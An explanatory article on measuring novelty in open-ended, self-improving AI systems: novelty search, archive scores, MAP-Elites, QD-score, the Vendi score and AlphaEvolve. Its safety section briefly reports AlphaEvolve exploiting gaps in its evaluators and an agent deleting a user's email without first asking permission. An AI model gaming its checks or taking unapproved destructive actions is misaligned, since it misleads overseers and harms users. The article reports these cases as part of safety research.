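# Measuring genuine novelty in open-ended, self-improving AI systems

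## What is being measured, and new compared with what?

An open-ended AI system keeps producing new and meaningful things with no fixed end point. A self-improving system uses its own outputs to change its code, training or tools so that later outputs are better. Many current systems are both. They write programs, run them, keep the useful ones and build on those. They developed from evolutionary algorithms, which changed programs at random and made new ones from those that performed best. Today a language model usually makes the changes, and researchers have applied such systems to open problems in mathematics, to competitive programming and to the code of AI agents themselves.

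It is often easy to check whether a system's products are good, but much harder to check whether they are new. A program's score may rise because of a new algorithm, but the score alone cannot establish that. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, point out that the same rise may come from a better setting for an old algorithm, a mixture of ideas already in the language model, or a trick that works only for that scoring method.

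### A loop that proposes, tests and keeps

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes an agent as a program that runs such a model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's next input, and the loop continues until the model outputs an answer instead of a command.

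AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent for mathematics and algorithms, runs the usual open-ended loop. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) start it with a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a candidate program and returns a number. Each round, the system picks some of the better-scoring programs and gives them to a language model, which writes altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the system adds the best to the pool of programs it picks from in the next round. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted only a good mathematical object, they had the programs search for it, giving each a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to the language model can then start a search through millions of candidates that takes little compute.

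In a self-improving system, the loop also changes the system itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts such agents by what changes. Some update the model's parameters. Others leave the model unchanged and rewrite the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, belongs to the second group.

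Many systems keep an archive, a store of past behaviours or agents to compare with and build on. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses its archive to check a new program for novelty before running it. A neural network turns the program's code into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar items get similar lists, and the system compares this list with those of stored programs. Suppose the three closest have similarities of 0.71, 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. The highest is above 0.95, the paper's example threshold, so the program goes to a model judge, a language model that rates or classifies an artifact against written instructions. Here, the judge decides whether the program is meaningfully different. If the highest similarity had been 0.93, the program would have run straight away.

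How far to trust a model judge depends on what it is judging. Pelleriti and colleagues had a model sort code edits into nine types, such as bug fixes and architecture changes, and had people relabel 200 of the edits blind. The people's labels matched the model's exactly for 74.5% of those edits. That is decent agreement about types of edit, but it doesn't show whether a model can recognise an original idea.

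Novelty can appear in a program's code, in its behaviour when it runs, in the range of tasks the system can do, or in the finished result, and something new by one of these measures may not be new by another. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best program and sent the exact prompt from each moment back to a language model ten times. The resulting programs nearly always ran. In the median case, none of the ten was identical to the original, yet they recovered 76% of its score. Those ten programs would all count as new if compared with the original by code, but as roughly equivalent, though somewhat worse, if compared by score.

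An agent can also gain new abilities even if its code changes little. One that has written itself a better search tool, for example, may finish tasks that its predecessors failed. A new process, however, may not produce a new result. Franceschelli and Musolesi give the example of a chef who invents a new way to cut carrots and serves the same stew. Routine steps can also produce something nobody has made before.

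### Three reference sets

Calling an artifact new requires a reference set, meaning the earlier things it is compared with. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) gives a small example. The reference set is a text that contains only the words "hello" and "world", and the new artifact is the string "lloyd". Of the string's five letters, only y is missing from the reference text. Two of its four pairs of neighbouring letters are missing (oy and yd), as are two of its three triples and both of its runs of four. The string is therefore 20% new when measured by single letters and 100% new when measured by runs of four. It would be 0% new at every length if the reference text also contained "lloyd".

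Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes two of the reference sets that matter for AI. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is valuable and new to the person who had it. It is also H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first. Judgments of H-creativity are provisional, since Boden makes them only "so far as we know".

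The terms "new to the system" and "new to the record" apply the same distinction to machines, but do not require the result to be valuable. BACON, a family of programs that researchers began in the 1970s, found Kepler's third law of planetary motion from measurements made in earlier centuries. The law was new to the program but had been on record for more than three hundred years.

Unlike BACON, a language model has probably been trained on Kepler's work and much of the rest of the record, so its training data make a third reference set. A theorem published after a model's training ended is already in the record but may still be new relative to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a model's output with all of its training data, 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents, and marks long, unusual passages that appear there word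 for word. In a story in the style of Tolkien, it marked the line "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct solution to a competition problem, it marked the line that calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten.

Checking output for text matches requires the full training data, which companies often keep private. The check compares only wording, so an old idea in new words passes as new, and the result is at best an upper limit on novelty. A match also does not prove that the model copied. Random letters would score very high on such a test, so *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is low when either value is low. An output with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 gets 0.18, where a plain average would give 0.5.

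One of AlphaEvolve's results shows how awkward the three comparisons can be to apply. In the finite version of the Kakeya problem, the aim is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve produced a construction for four dimensions. Georgiev and colleagues found that, apart from trivial changes of variable, it matched a published construction everywhere outside a three-dimensional slice and was fairly similar inside the slice. It refined the smaller terms in the formula for the set's size. The construction was therefore new to the system but only partly new to the published record. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, but its language model could have been trained on that paper, so it is unclear whether the construction was new relative to the training data.

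### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity by how the new thing comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside an established style or theory and finds things that its rules already allowed. BACON was exploratory because its programmers had set it to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first, whereas the scientists it imitated had to ask whether nature had any mathematical patterns. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

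These categories are hard to apply because any rule change, however trivial, permits things that were impossible before. Boden therefore concedes that somebody has to judge whether a change was deep or minor, which cannot be done by counting differences alone.

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents built on language models can combine and explore but cannot transform, because every step samples from a probability model of what people have already written. They infer this from how the models work and have no test to back it. They also say that testing for transformational creativity is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. Their argument gives little attention to what the rest of the loop contributes. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex who were evolving oscillator circuits in physical hardware and ended up with a primitive radio receiver, although nobody had included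 radio in the problem. The circuit was picking up a signal from a nearby computer monitor, and its behaviour depended on accidents such as a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in. A loop that tests its proposals against something outside the model can take in information that the model never had, but whether that is enough for transformation is an empirical question.

### Why recombination is not the opposite of novelty

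Recombination means joining existing parts in an arrangement not used before, without changing the parts. People often dismiss a machine's achievement as "only" recombination, a standard that most human inventions would also fail.

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners describe what is new in each invention with codes from a list of about 161,000 technologies, and they add a code when the existing ones do not suffice. 77% of the patents have two or more codes, and the share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but about 60% of patents still introduced a combination that no earlier patent had, mostly of technologies already on the list.

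The other 40% repeat a known combination of codes, although patent law required each of these inventions to be novel and non-obvious. Whatever was new about them was at a finer level of detail than the codes describe. A part at one level of description is itself a combination at a finer one, so whether an artifact counts as "mere recombination" depends heavily on how it is divided into parts.

Selection separates good combinations from bad ones. Boden remarks that a computer can join stored concepts "till kingdom come" and that the difficulty is getting it to produce and keep the interesting ones. AlphaEvolve's evaluator does some of this selecting. Georgiev and colleagues tried the system on 67 problems; it matched the best known solution in most of them and improved on it in several. They think it is best at results already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the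 time to find "the right combination of standard ideas", and likely the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. The improved solutions are still new compared with the existing record, even if they combine standard ideas.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI-driven research rely on assumptions about novelty. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", since it could design better machines than people can. Continued progress of this kind requires each round of improvement to expand what the next can do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that studies have not established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Judging by the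 patent record, even machines that only recombined existing ideas could go on for a very long time before running out of combinations, which weakens one quick argument for pessimism.

Measuring novelty can also show that a system has stalled while its score is still rising slowly. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code added were identical to ones deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over the course of 118 of the runs. Restoring a deleted line is not always wasteful, since human programmers do it when they try two alternatives. A second test, on mathematical tasks, gives stronger evidence of stalling. The researchers took programs from partway through a run and used a standard optimiser to adjust their numerical constants, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result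 equalled or beat the run's final best score. Much of the late progress on those tasks therefore came from tuning.

The remaining reason is safety. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They start from the definition of open-endedness, under which any observer who stops learning today will eventually find the system's output harder to predict than it is now. Tests written today cover only what their writers could foresee, so a system may pass all of them, with every artifact below the accepted level of risk, and later produce one above it. Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the system's whole future course and that testing must continue for as long as the system runs.

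The argument is weak where it moves from unpredictable to dangerous. A chess program's moves are hard to predict but harmless, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a later loss of alignment with human values. Not all of their incidents fit the argument either. In one, an agent began deleting a user's email after its memory compression dropped an instruction to ask first, a memory failure that has little to do with invention. AlphaEvolve is a better example, though a harmless one. Georgiev and colleagues saw it exploit gaps in their evaluators. For instance, a check that some quantity stayed positive everywhere tested only separate points, because the people who wrote it had not foreseen what the system would try.

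How far the argument applies depends on whether the novelty is in the system's code or in its abilities. Tests of behaviour can remain adequate however much of the code is new, as long as the system still does the same things, but they don't cover new abilities that nobody thought to test.

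## How does an archive give a behaviour a novelty score?

The most direct way to score a behaviour as new to the system is to measure how far it lies from the behaviours the system has already produced. Lehman and Stanley (2008) built an algorithm called novelty search on this measurement in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Novelty search breeds from the candidates whose behaviour differs most from earlier behaviour, whereas an ordinary evolutionary algorithm breeds from those that come closest to a goal. It uses the goal only to check whether a candidate has reached it.

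### The score and the archive

Novelty search runs each new candidate and records its behaviour as a behavioural descriptor, a list of numbers that the researcher has chosen to stand for it. The algorithm then finds the k closest descriptors in the current population and the archive, and averages their distances:

ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here ρ(x) is the novelty score of behaviour x, and d₁ to dₖ are the distances, usually straight-line, to its k nearest neighbours. The highest-scoring candidates become the parents of the next ones. A behaviour that scores above a threshold also enters the archive, so a record of it remains after the population stops producing it.

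Suppose that k is 2, that each descriptor has two numbers, and that the archive holds (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (4,4). This example leaves out the population to keep the sums short. The candidate (1,1) is 1 away from both (1,0) and (0,1), so it scores 1.0. The candidate (5,5) is 1.41 from (4,4) and 6.40 from its second-nearest neighbour, so it scores the average, about 3.9. The candidate (5,4) is 1 from (4,4) and 5.66 from (1,0), so it scores about 3.3. If the system has already stored (5,5), however, (5,4) has two neighbours at distance 1 and scores only 1.0.

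The behaviour (5,4) was the same for both of those scores. With a threshold of 3, whichever of (5,4) and (5,5) arrives first enters the archive and keeps the other out. For example, (5,5) would score only 1.2 once (5,4) was there. A novelty score therefore describes a behaviour relative to one archive at one moment, so scores from runs with different histories are not directly comparable, even if the runs use the same descriptor and k.

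In the 2008 experiments, the threshold started at 3.0 and the program adjusted it during the run. The program lowered the threshold by 5% if none of 2,500 consecutive candidates entered the archive, and raised it by 20% if more than four did. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. These rules keep entries arriving at a steady rate, which helps the search but makes the size of the archive a poor measure of continuing novelty. When no candidate qualifies, the threshold drops until smaller differences are enough. Over a full run of 250,000 candidates, random entry alone would add about 250 entries.

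### The deceptive maze

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the fullest account of the experiment that made the method known. A simulated robot has to get from one point in a maze to another within a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four more indicate roughly where the goal is. A small neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. The networks evolve under the NEAT algorithm, which starts with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. A run succeeds if some robot finishes within five units of the goal.

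Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with three scores. The objective-based score rose as the robot's final position got closer to the goal. The novelty score used the final position as the descriptor, with k set to 15. The third score was a random number, as a control. On a medium maze, novelty search and objective-based search each succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 candidates on average and objective-based search about 56,000. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. On a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, objective-based search in three and random selection in four.

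The hard maze has dead ends that bring a robot close to the goal, with a wall in between, while the real route first leads away from the goal. A robot stuck in one of these dead ends therefore gets a better objective-based score than one that has started on the real route, and selection fills the population with stuck robots. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. Under the novelty score, the first robot to stop in a dead end scores well, but as others join it, the distances between them shrink and their scores fall. A robot that stops somewhere new then outscores them, even if it is further from the goal. Since the maze is closed, the robots soon use up the places that are easy to reach. After that, only robots that can steer round walls end up anywhere new, and eventually one of them stops at the goal.

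The random control shows that novelty search is more than undirected wandering. On the hard maze, following the objective worked no better than the random control, so the objective was a bad guide there.

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search had a smaller advantage on a harder problem, getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Early robots all fall over, and an objective that rewards distance can favour the one that falls furthest. Novelty search, using the robot's position at each second as the descriptor, produced walkers that covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for objective-based search. The best walkers covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with objective-based search.

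These results show that rewarding distance from past behaviour can be a good way to find something useful when the obvious objective misleads the search. They don't establish whether the score is a good measure of novelty, and most of its known weaknesses concern that question.

### Settings that nobody had tested

The value of k sets how many earlier visits it takes for a place to count as explored. In the example above, setting k to 1 cuts the score of (5,5) from 3.9 to 1.4, not much more than the 1.0 of (1,1), because the single entry at (4,4) is enough for that corner to count as explored. A very large k averages in distances to behaviours on the far side of the space, so anything near the edge scores well even if its surroundings are crowded.

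Lehman and Stanley chose 15 nearest neighbours and wrote that moderate changes to this number made little difference. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, point out that Lehman and Stanley gave no figures to support this, and that the vast majority of later researchers used 15 without testing it. When *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared values on four mazes, 15 did best on the medium and hard ones, but 10 gave the most successes on the most difficult maze. So 15 is a reasonable default for this kind of maze, but there is little reason to expect it to carry over to programs or proofs.

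The rule for admitting behaviours to the archive also varies. Gomes and colleagues describe systems that store the few highest scorers of each generation, systems that store candidates at random, and systems that keep no archive and compare candidates only with the current population. Their experiments in six simulated mazes showed that such choices can significantly affect both success and how evenly the search covers the space. The argument for random admission is that storing only very novel behaviours may penalise areas worth searching again. Random admission also helps with measuring novelty, because it makes the archive a fair sample of what the system has done, whereas a novelty threshold fills it with the most unusual behaviours.

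### When old behaviours score as new

Comparing every candidate with every stored behaviour gets slower as the archive grows, so researchers usually cap its size. Lehman and Stanley tried a cap of 250 in the hard maze, with each new entry overwriting the oldest. The search succeeded in all 40 runs and was not significantly slower. But the maze is an easy case because it is small and closed, so 250 points cover it fairly densely.

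Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, tested a harder case, a simulated four-legged "ant" in a large maze, with a descriptor of 32 numbers that gave its position at 16 points along its path. They rescored the behaviours of an early generation at each later generation. If the archive works, those scores should fall and stay low, because the behaviours are no longer new. With caps of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, the scores fell at first and then rose again, in one case above their starting level. Larger archives did better. There were only three runs per setting, so the exact sizes mean little, but the cause is clear: once an archive has lost its record of a region, behaviours from that region are far from everything it still holds, so they score as novel again.

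A search in this state can cycle, revisiting the same behaviours and scoring them as new each time, because a capped archive measures novelty only against the behaviours the system has kept. Someone watching only the scores would think the system was still inventing.

As a remedy, Salehi and colleagues propose replacing the archive with two neural networks. The first has fixed random parameters and turns any descriptor into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output for each behaviour the search encounters. The novelty score is the size of the difference between the two outputs, which is close to zero for familiar behaviours and larger for unfamiliar ones. In the ant maze, behaviours from early generations mostly stayed familiar under this score, and computing it took about a quarter as long as with an archive of 6,000.

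I would expect this to be harder to audit, though.

Unlike a trained network, an archive can show which earlier behaviours a candidate resembles. Networks also tend to forget old examples as they train on new ones, so using a network instead of an archive may only replace one kind of forgetting with another.

Backtracking can sometimes help a search. Lehman and Stanley had presented the archive as a way to prevent it, but Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that this is at best half of what the archive does. In their example, behaviours can lie only on a track wound into a flat spiral, so two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the track. Straight-line distance gave lower novelty scores towards the centre, and searches without an archive failed to cover the spiral. With an unlimited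 archive, the outer turns filled up with stored points, scores there fell, and the population moved back towards the centre. It kept moving out and in, less each time, until it had covered the whole spiral.

Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to drive the population all the way back, and reliable coverage required more than 1,000. Salehi and colleagues got much better coverage by also drawing parents from the archive, guided by a score for how often a parent's recent offspring had landed in empty regions. They acknowledge that the spiral is a toy problem with only one path between any two points. Real behaviour spaces usually have many.

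### Many dimensions and too much room

Distances become less informative as descriptors get longer. Two random points in a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are about 12.9 apart on average, and almost all pairs are between 12 and 14 apart. A candidate's nearest neighbour is then hardly nearer than its furthest, so candidates get almost the same novelty score. Most descriptors in the novelty search literature had fewer than eight numbers when Salehi and colleagues reviewed it in 2021, but a text embedding can have more than 1,500.

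But when Lehman and Stanley lengthened the maze descriptor to 400 numbers, recording the robot's position at 200 moments, novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They credit NEAT, which evolves simple networks before complicated ones and so produces chaotic behaviour late. It probably also helped that a robot's position at one moment is close to its position at the next, so the 400 numbers vary together far more than random ones would. How badly a long descriptor performs depends on how many of its numbers vary independently, which its length alone does not determine.

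Novelty search can fail in a large behaviour space even when the descriptor is short. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, robots could drive off into empty space and earn good novelty scores for each new direction without any skill at getting round walls. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, and objective-based search in 2. Even in the closed maze, a search that continues after reaching the goal can produce more and more complex networks that make the robot stop in very slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find this underwhelming.

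One remedy is a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate must meet before it can become a parent, such as ending its run inside the maze. The researcher can fix the condition in advance or let it tighten as the population improves. Other systems combine novelty with the objective by taking a weighted sum of the two scores, treating them as separate goals, or selecting half the population on each. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate found in each region of the behaviour space. Lehman and Stanley report a replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which selecting for novelty alone found a way through the maze fastest, while combining novelty with the objective found more exact solutions.

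All of these methods steer the search away from useless variation by adding some judgement of what is useful. They don't change the novelty score itself, so among the candidates that pass, a trivial difference still scores as high as an important one of the same size.

### Does novelty predict improvement when a language model makes the changes?

The maze robots changed by random mutation, whereas a language model's rewrites are already aimed at improving the solution, so the case for rewarding novelty may be weaker. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop and analysed about 72,000 candidate solutions. The eight tasks were finding short tours of 30 and of 60 cities, writing prompts for summarising dialogue and for simplifying text, finding equations for two oscillators, and writing rules for packing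 two sets of items into as few bins as possible. Each run lasted 30 generations and drew its parents from the best-performing fifth of the pool. Zhang and colleagues measured novelty but did not select for it.

One novelty score is the distance from a solution to the closest earlier one. This is the archive score with k, the number of nearest neighbours, set to 1 and every earlier solution kept. The distance depends on the task. For tours, it is the share of city-to-city links that differ, so two 30-city tours with 24 links in common are 0.2 apart. For prompts, it is the distance between embeddings. For equations and packing rules, it is based on outputs for a fixed set of inputs, so rewriting an earlier program without changing what it does gives a score of zero.

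Average novelty did not predict a run's final performance. A model whose novelty was one standard deviation higher finished 0.027 standard deviations lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and novelty explained about 0.1% of the variation in final performance. A model's performance without any evolution explained about 10%. The best predictor was the share of generations in which a run beat its previous best, which explained about 20%, but this is nearly circular because a run that keeps improving will usually end up high.

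Within a single generation, novelty was associated with more improvements when the solutions were close together, but the association weakened as they spread out. In the study's regression, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty was associated with a change in improvement of 0.07 standard deviations when the spread was average, 0.16 when the spread was one standard deviation below average, and about −0.02 when it was one above. These effects are small, but they suggest that a new variation on a good solution is worth more than a solution that is very different from it.

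Part of the explanation may be that the novelty score doesn't measure quality. A random shuffle of 60 cities shares only about two links with any given earlier tour, so the distance between them is about 0.97, close to the maximum. A model that writes nearly random tours will therefore get a high novelty score. On the 60-city task, Mistral-7B-Instruct's novelty stayed high, but this didn't lead to shorter tours. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was about as good at the start, settled into one region of possible tours and kept improving.

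These findings don't contradict the maze result, because Lehman and Stanley selected for novelty on a problem built to make the objective misleading, while Zhang and colleagues selected for performance on tasks where small improvements were often available. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether selecting for novelty would have helped the language models. They also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and say that averaging over several neighbours might give a different answer.

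## What do scores for quality and diversity add?

A novelty score doesn't measure quality, so researchers also use quality-diversity algorithms, which look for many different behaviours, each as good as possible of its kind. Scores have been developed that combine quality and diversity. The standard ones rely on a grid popularised by the MAP-Elites algorithm, and they share its main limitation. The researcher has to decide in advance how many kinds of behaviour there can be.

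### One winner per cell

Mouret and Clune describe MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). A researcher using it chooses a measure of quality and a few descriptors. For robot designs, the quality might be speed, and the descriptors height and weight. The researcher then divides each descriptor's range into intervals, which gives a grid where each cell stands for one kind of robot, such as tall and light.

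The algorithm starts by placing some random designs in their cells. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy of the design there, and tests the copy to find its quality and its cell. The copy goes in if that cell is empty or holds a worse design. The copy often belongs in a different cell from its parent, so a change to a heavy robot can produce the best light robot so far. AlphaEvolve borrows from this method, and *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) uses such a grid to keep a varied stock of cosmology programs.

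Lehman and Stanley's earlier algorithm, novelty search with local competition, gives each candidate the usual nearest-neighbour novelty score and a score for how well it performs compared with those same neighbours. Candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores have the best chance of becoming parents. The algorithm has no cells, so a candidate's rivals depend on what else the run has produced, and early in a run they may be very different from it. In MAP-Elites the cells stay where they are, and a filled cell never becomes empty again, so the search can't lose a kind of behaviour and later count it as new.

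Mouret and Clune compared the two algorithms on small neural networks that recognise patterns, with 20 runs each. MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better networks for them, but the paper was a draft and they called the data preliminary. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, got more mixed results with simulated robots in mazes. On their hardest maze, a version of novelty search with local competition was among the best of fifteen methods.

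### A map of gaits

The best-known early use of MAP-Elites was to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, described each gait by the share of time that each leg touched the ground, rounded to one of five values. Five possible values for each of six legs give 15,625 cells. The quality score was walking speed. Over about two weeks, a computer simulated 40 million gaits and filled about 13,000 of the cells.

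After an injury, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures its actual speed, and revises the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted. Across four kinds of damage, this typically took eight trials and about a minute. With one leg missing, the robot walked at a median of 0.21 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. A similar trial-and-error method without the map, working directly on the 36 numbers that control a gait, found no gait that worked.

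The gait that worked after the robot was damaged was already in the map, so it was not a new one. The map was useful because it held thousands of decent alternatives, and nobody had to know beforehand which one a damaged robot would need.

### Coverage and QD-score

Coverage is the share of cells that hold something:

coverage = filled cells / all cells that can be filled

The number of cells that can be filled is usually unknown, since some may be physically impossible to fill. Mouret and Clune count only the cells that at least one run of any algorithm has filled, so full coverage means finding every kind that any run has found. Coverage does not measure quality.

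Pugh and colleagues add the quality with the QD-score, which is the sum of the best quality found in each of the grid's t cells:

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

An empty cell adds 0 to the QD-score. In one of the mazes tested, the grid had 1,024 cells and a robot that reached the goal scored 1,000, so the maximum was 1,024,000. Most runs of MAP-Elites scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three runs had also filled every cell, but many of their cells held robots that just drove around inside the main dead end, which lowered the QD-score without affecting coverage.

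The weakness of the QD-score is that it mixes improvement with novelty. Suppose four cells of a ten-cell grid hold solutions of quality 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, giving a QD-score of 2.0. The system then replaces the 0.2 with a 0.8 and fills a fifth cell with a solution of quality 0.1. The QD-score rises by 0.7 to 2.7, but only 0.1 of that rise comes from a new kind of behaviour, and the rest comes from improving an existing kind.

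Even that split depends on where the quality scale starts. Adding 1 to every solution's quality changes nothing about the solutions, but it changes which event dominates the score:

| | Before | After | Rise | Part of the rise from the new cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 10 points |
| QD-score | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| QD-score with 1 added to each quality | 6.0 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

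Researchers often have to add such a constant, because filling a cell with a solution of negative quality would otherwise lower the score. In a robot-arm task in *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026), the constant was so large that the QD-score matched coverage to within one part in ten million. A rising QD-score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report coverage and the constant.

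### Counting kinds without a grid

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, measure diversity without any cells. They compare every item with every other on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), which gives a square table of similarities. They divide the table by the number of items, n, and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are n numbers, none of them negative, that sum to 1. The Vendi score is

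VS = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

where an eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing. When the items fall into groups that are identical inside and have nothing in common with each other, the non-zero eigenvalues are just each group's share of the items. Four equal groups give four eigenvalues of 0.25 and a score of 4, so the score works as an effective number of different items. Partial similarity gives values in between. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

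The Vendi score is more informative than the average difference between pairs, which many researchers use. With ten equal groups, the average difference is 0.90, and with twenty it is 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on sets of Wikipedia sentences with a known order of diversity. The Vendi score's rankings had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order, where 1 is perfect. The best measure, graph entropy, reached 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using the average difference at all.

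The Vendi score is an awkward measure of novelty, though, because it depends on how common each kind is. If a system has made 99 identical programs and then makes a completely different one, the score rises only from 1 to about 1.06. Copying the new program until the two kinds are equally common would raise it to 2, with no further invention. Su and colleagues found some version of this problem in every measure they tested, since none depended on the number of kinds alone.

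The Vendi score also leaves out quality, so a hundred random programs could score close to 100. Friedman and Dieng say that it needs a quality measure alongside it, and *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds each item's quality into the score. Neither version compares the items with anything outside the set, so copies of a hundred different published algorithms would score as well as a hundred equally varied inventions.

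### Why a fixed grid fills up

A grid of 15,625 cells can register at most 15,625 new kinds of behaviour, however long the system runs, because each cell can go from empty to full only once. Of Cully and colleagues' 40 million simulations, about 13,000 filled an empty cell, or roughly one in 3,000. The rest either improved on a gait already in the map or produced nothing worth storing.

Coverage must therefore level off, and so must the QD-score if quality has a maximum. Otherwise the QD-score could rise forever, but once the grid is full it would rise only because old kinds of behaviour were getting better. So neither number can show by itself that a system produces new things without end. A full grid doesn't show that the system has stopped either, since its latest behaviours may differ in ways the descriptors leave out.

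A finer grid only postpones the problem. With ten values per leg instead of five, the robot's map would have a million cells, but moving from one cell to the next would take a smaller change in gait. Some variants alter the shape of the cells. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) describes MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries, which moves the borders to suit the behaviours found so far. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (2016) presents a method that spreads a chosen number of cells over a space with many descriptors, where an ordinary grid would need too many. Neither method lets the number of kinds of behaviour grow without limit.

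The Vendi score has a ceiling as well. It can't exceed the number of items, and when the similarity of two items is the inner product of their embeddings, it can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embeddings. With 512-dimensional embeddings, a system that had invented a million different things would score at most 512.

### Archives that grow or move

An unstructured archive, like the one in novelty search, has a distance threshold instead of cells. It can grow as the search reaches new territory, but it still fills up if the descriptors have fixed limits. For example, a square with sides of length 1 fits fewer than 140 points that are all at least 0.1 apart. Without fixed limits the archive never fills up, but a robot can keep earning credit by driving further into empty space, as in Lehman and Stanley's open maze.

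*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses an archive that grows to cover the region the search reaches. It describes each behaviour with an embedding of 2,560 numbers, and a grid with just two values per number would need more than 10⁷⁷⁰ cells. Its archive is a variant of Cluster-Elites, an algorithm that moves its cells as the search proceeds but caps their number in advance. Moving the cells makes coverage harder to interpret, because a cell can fill or empty when a border shifts, even if the system's output hasn't changed.

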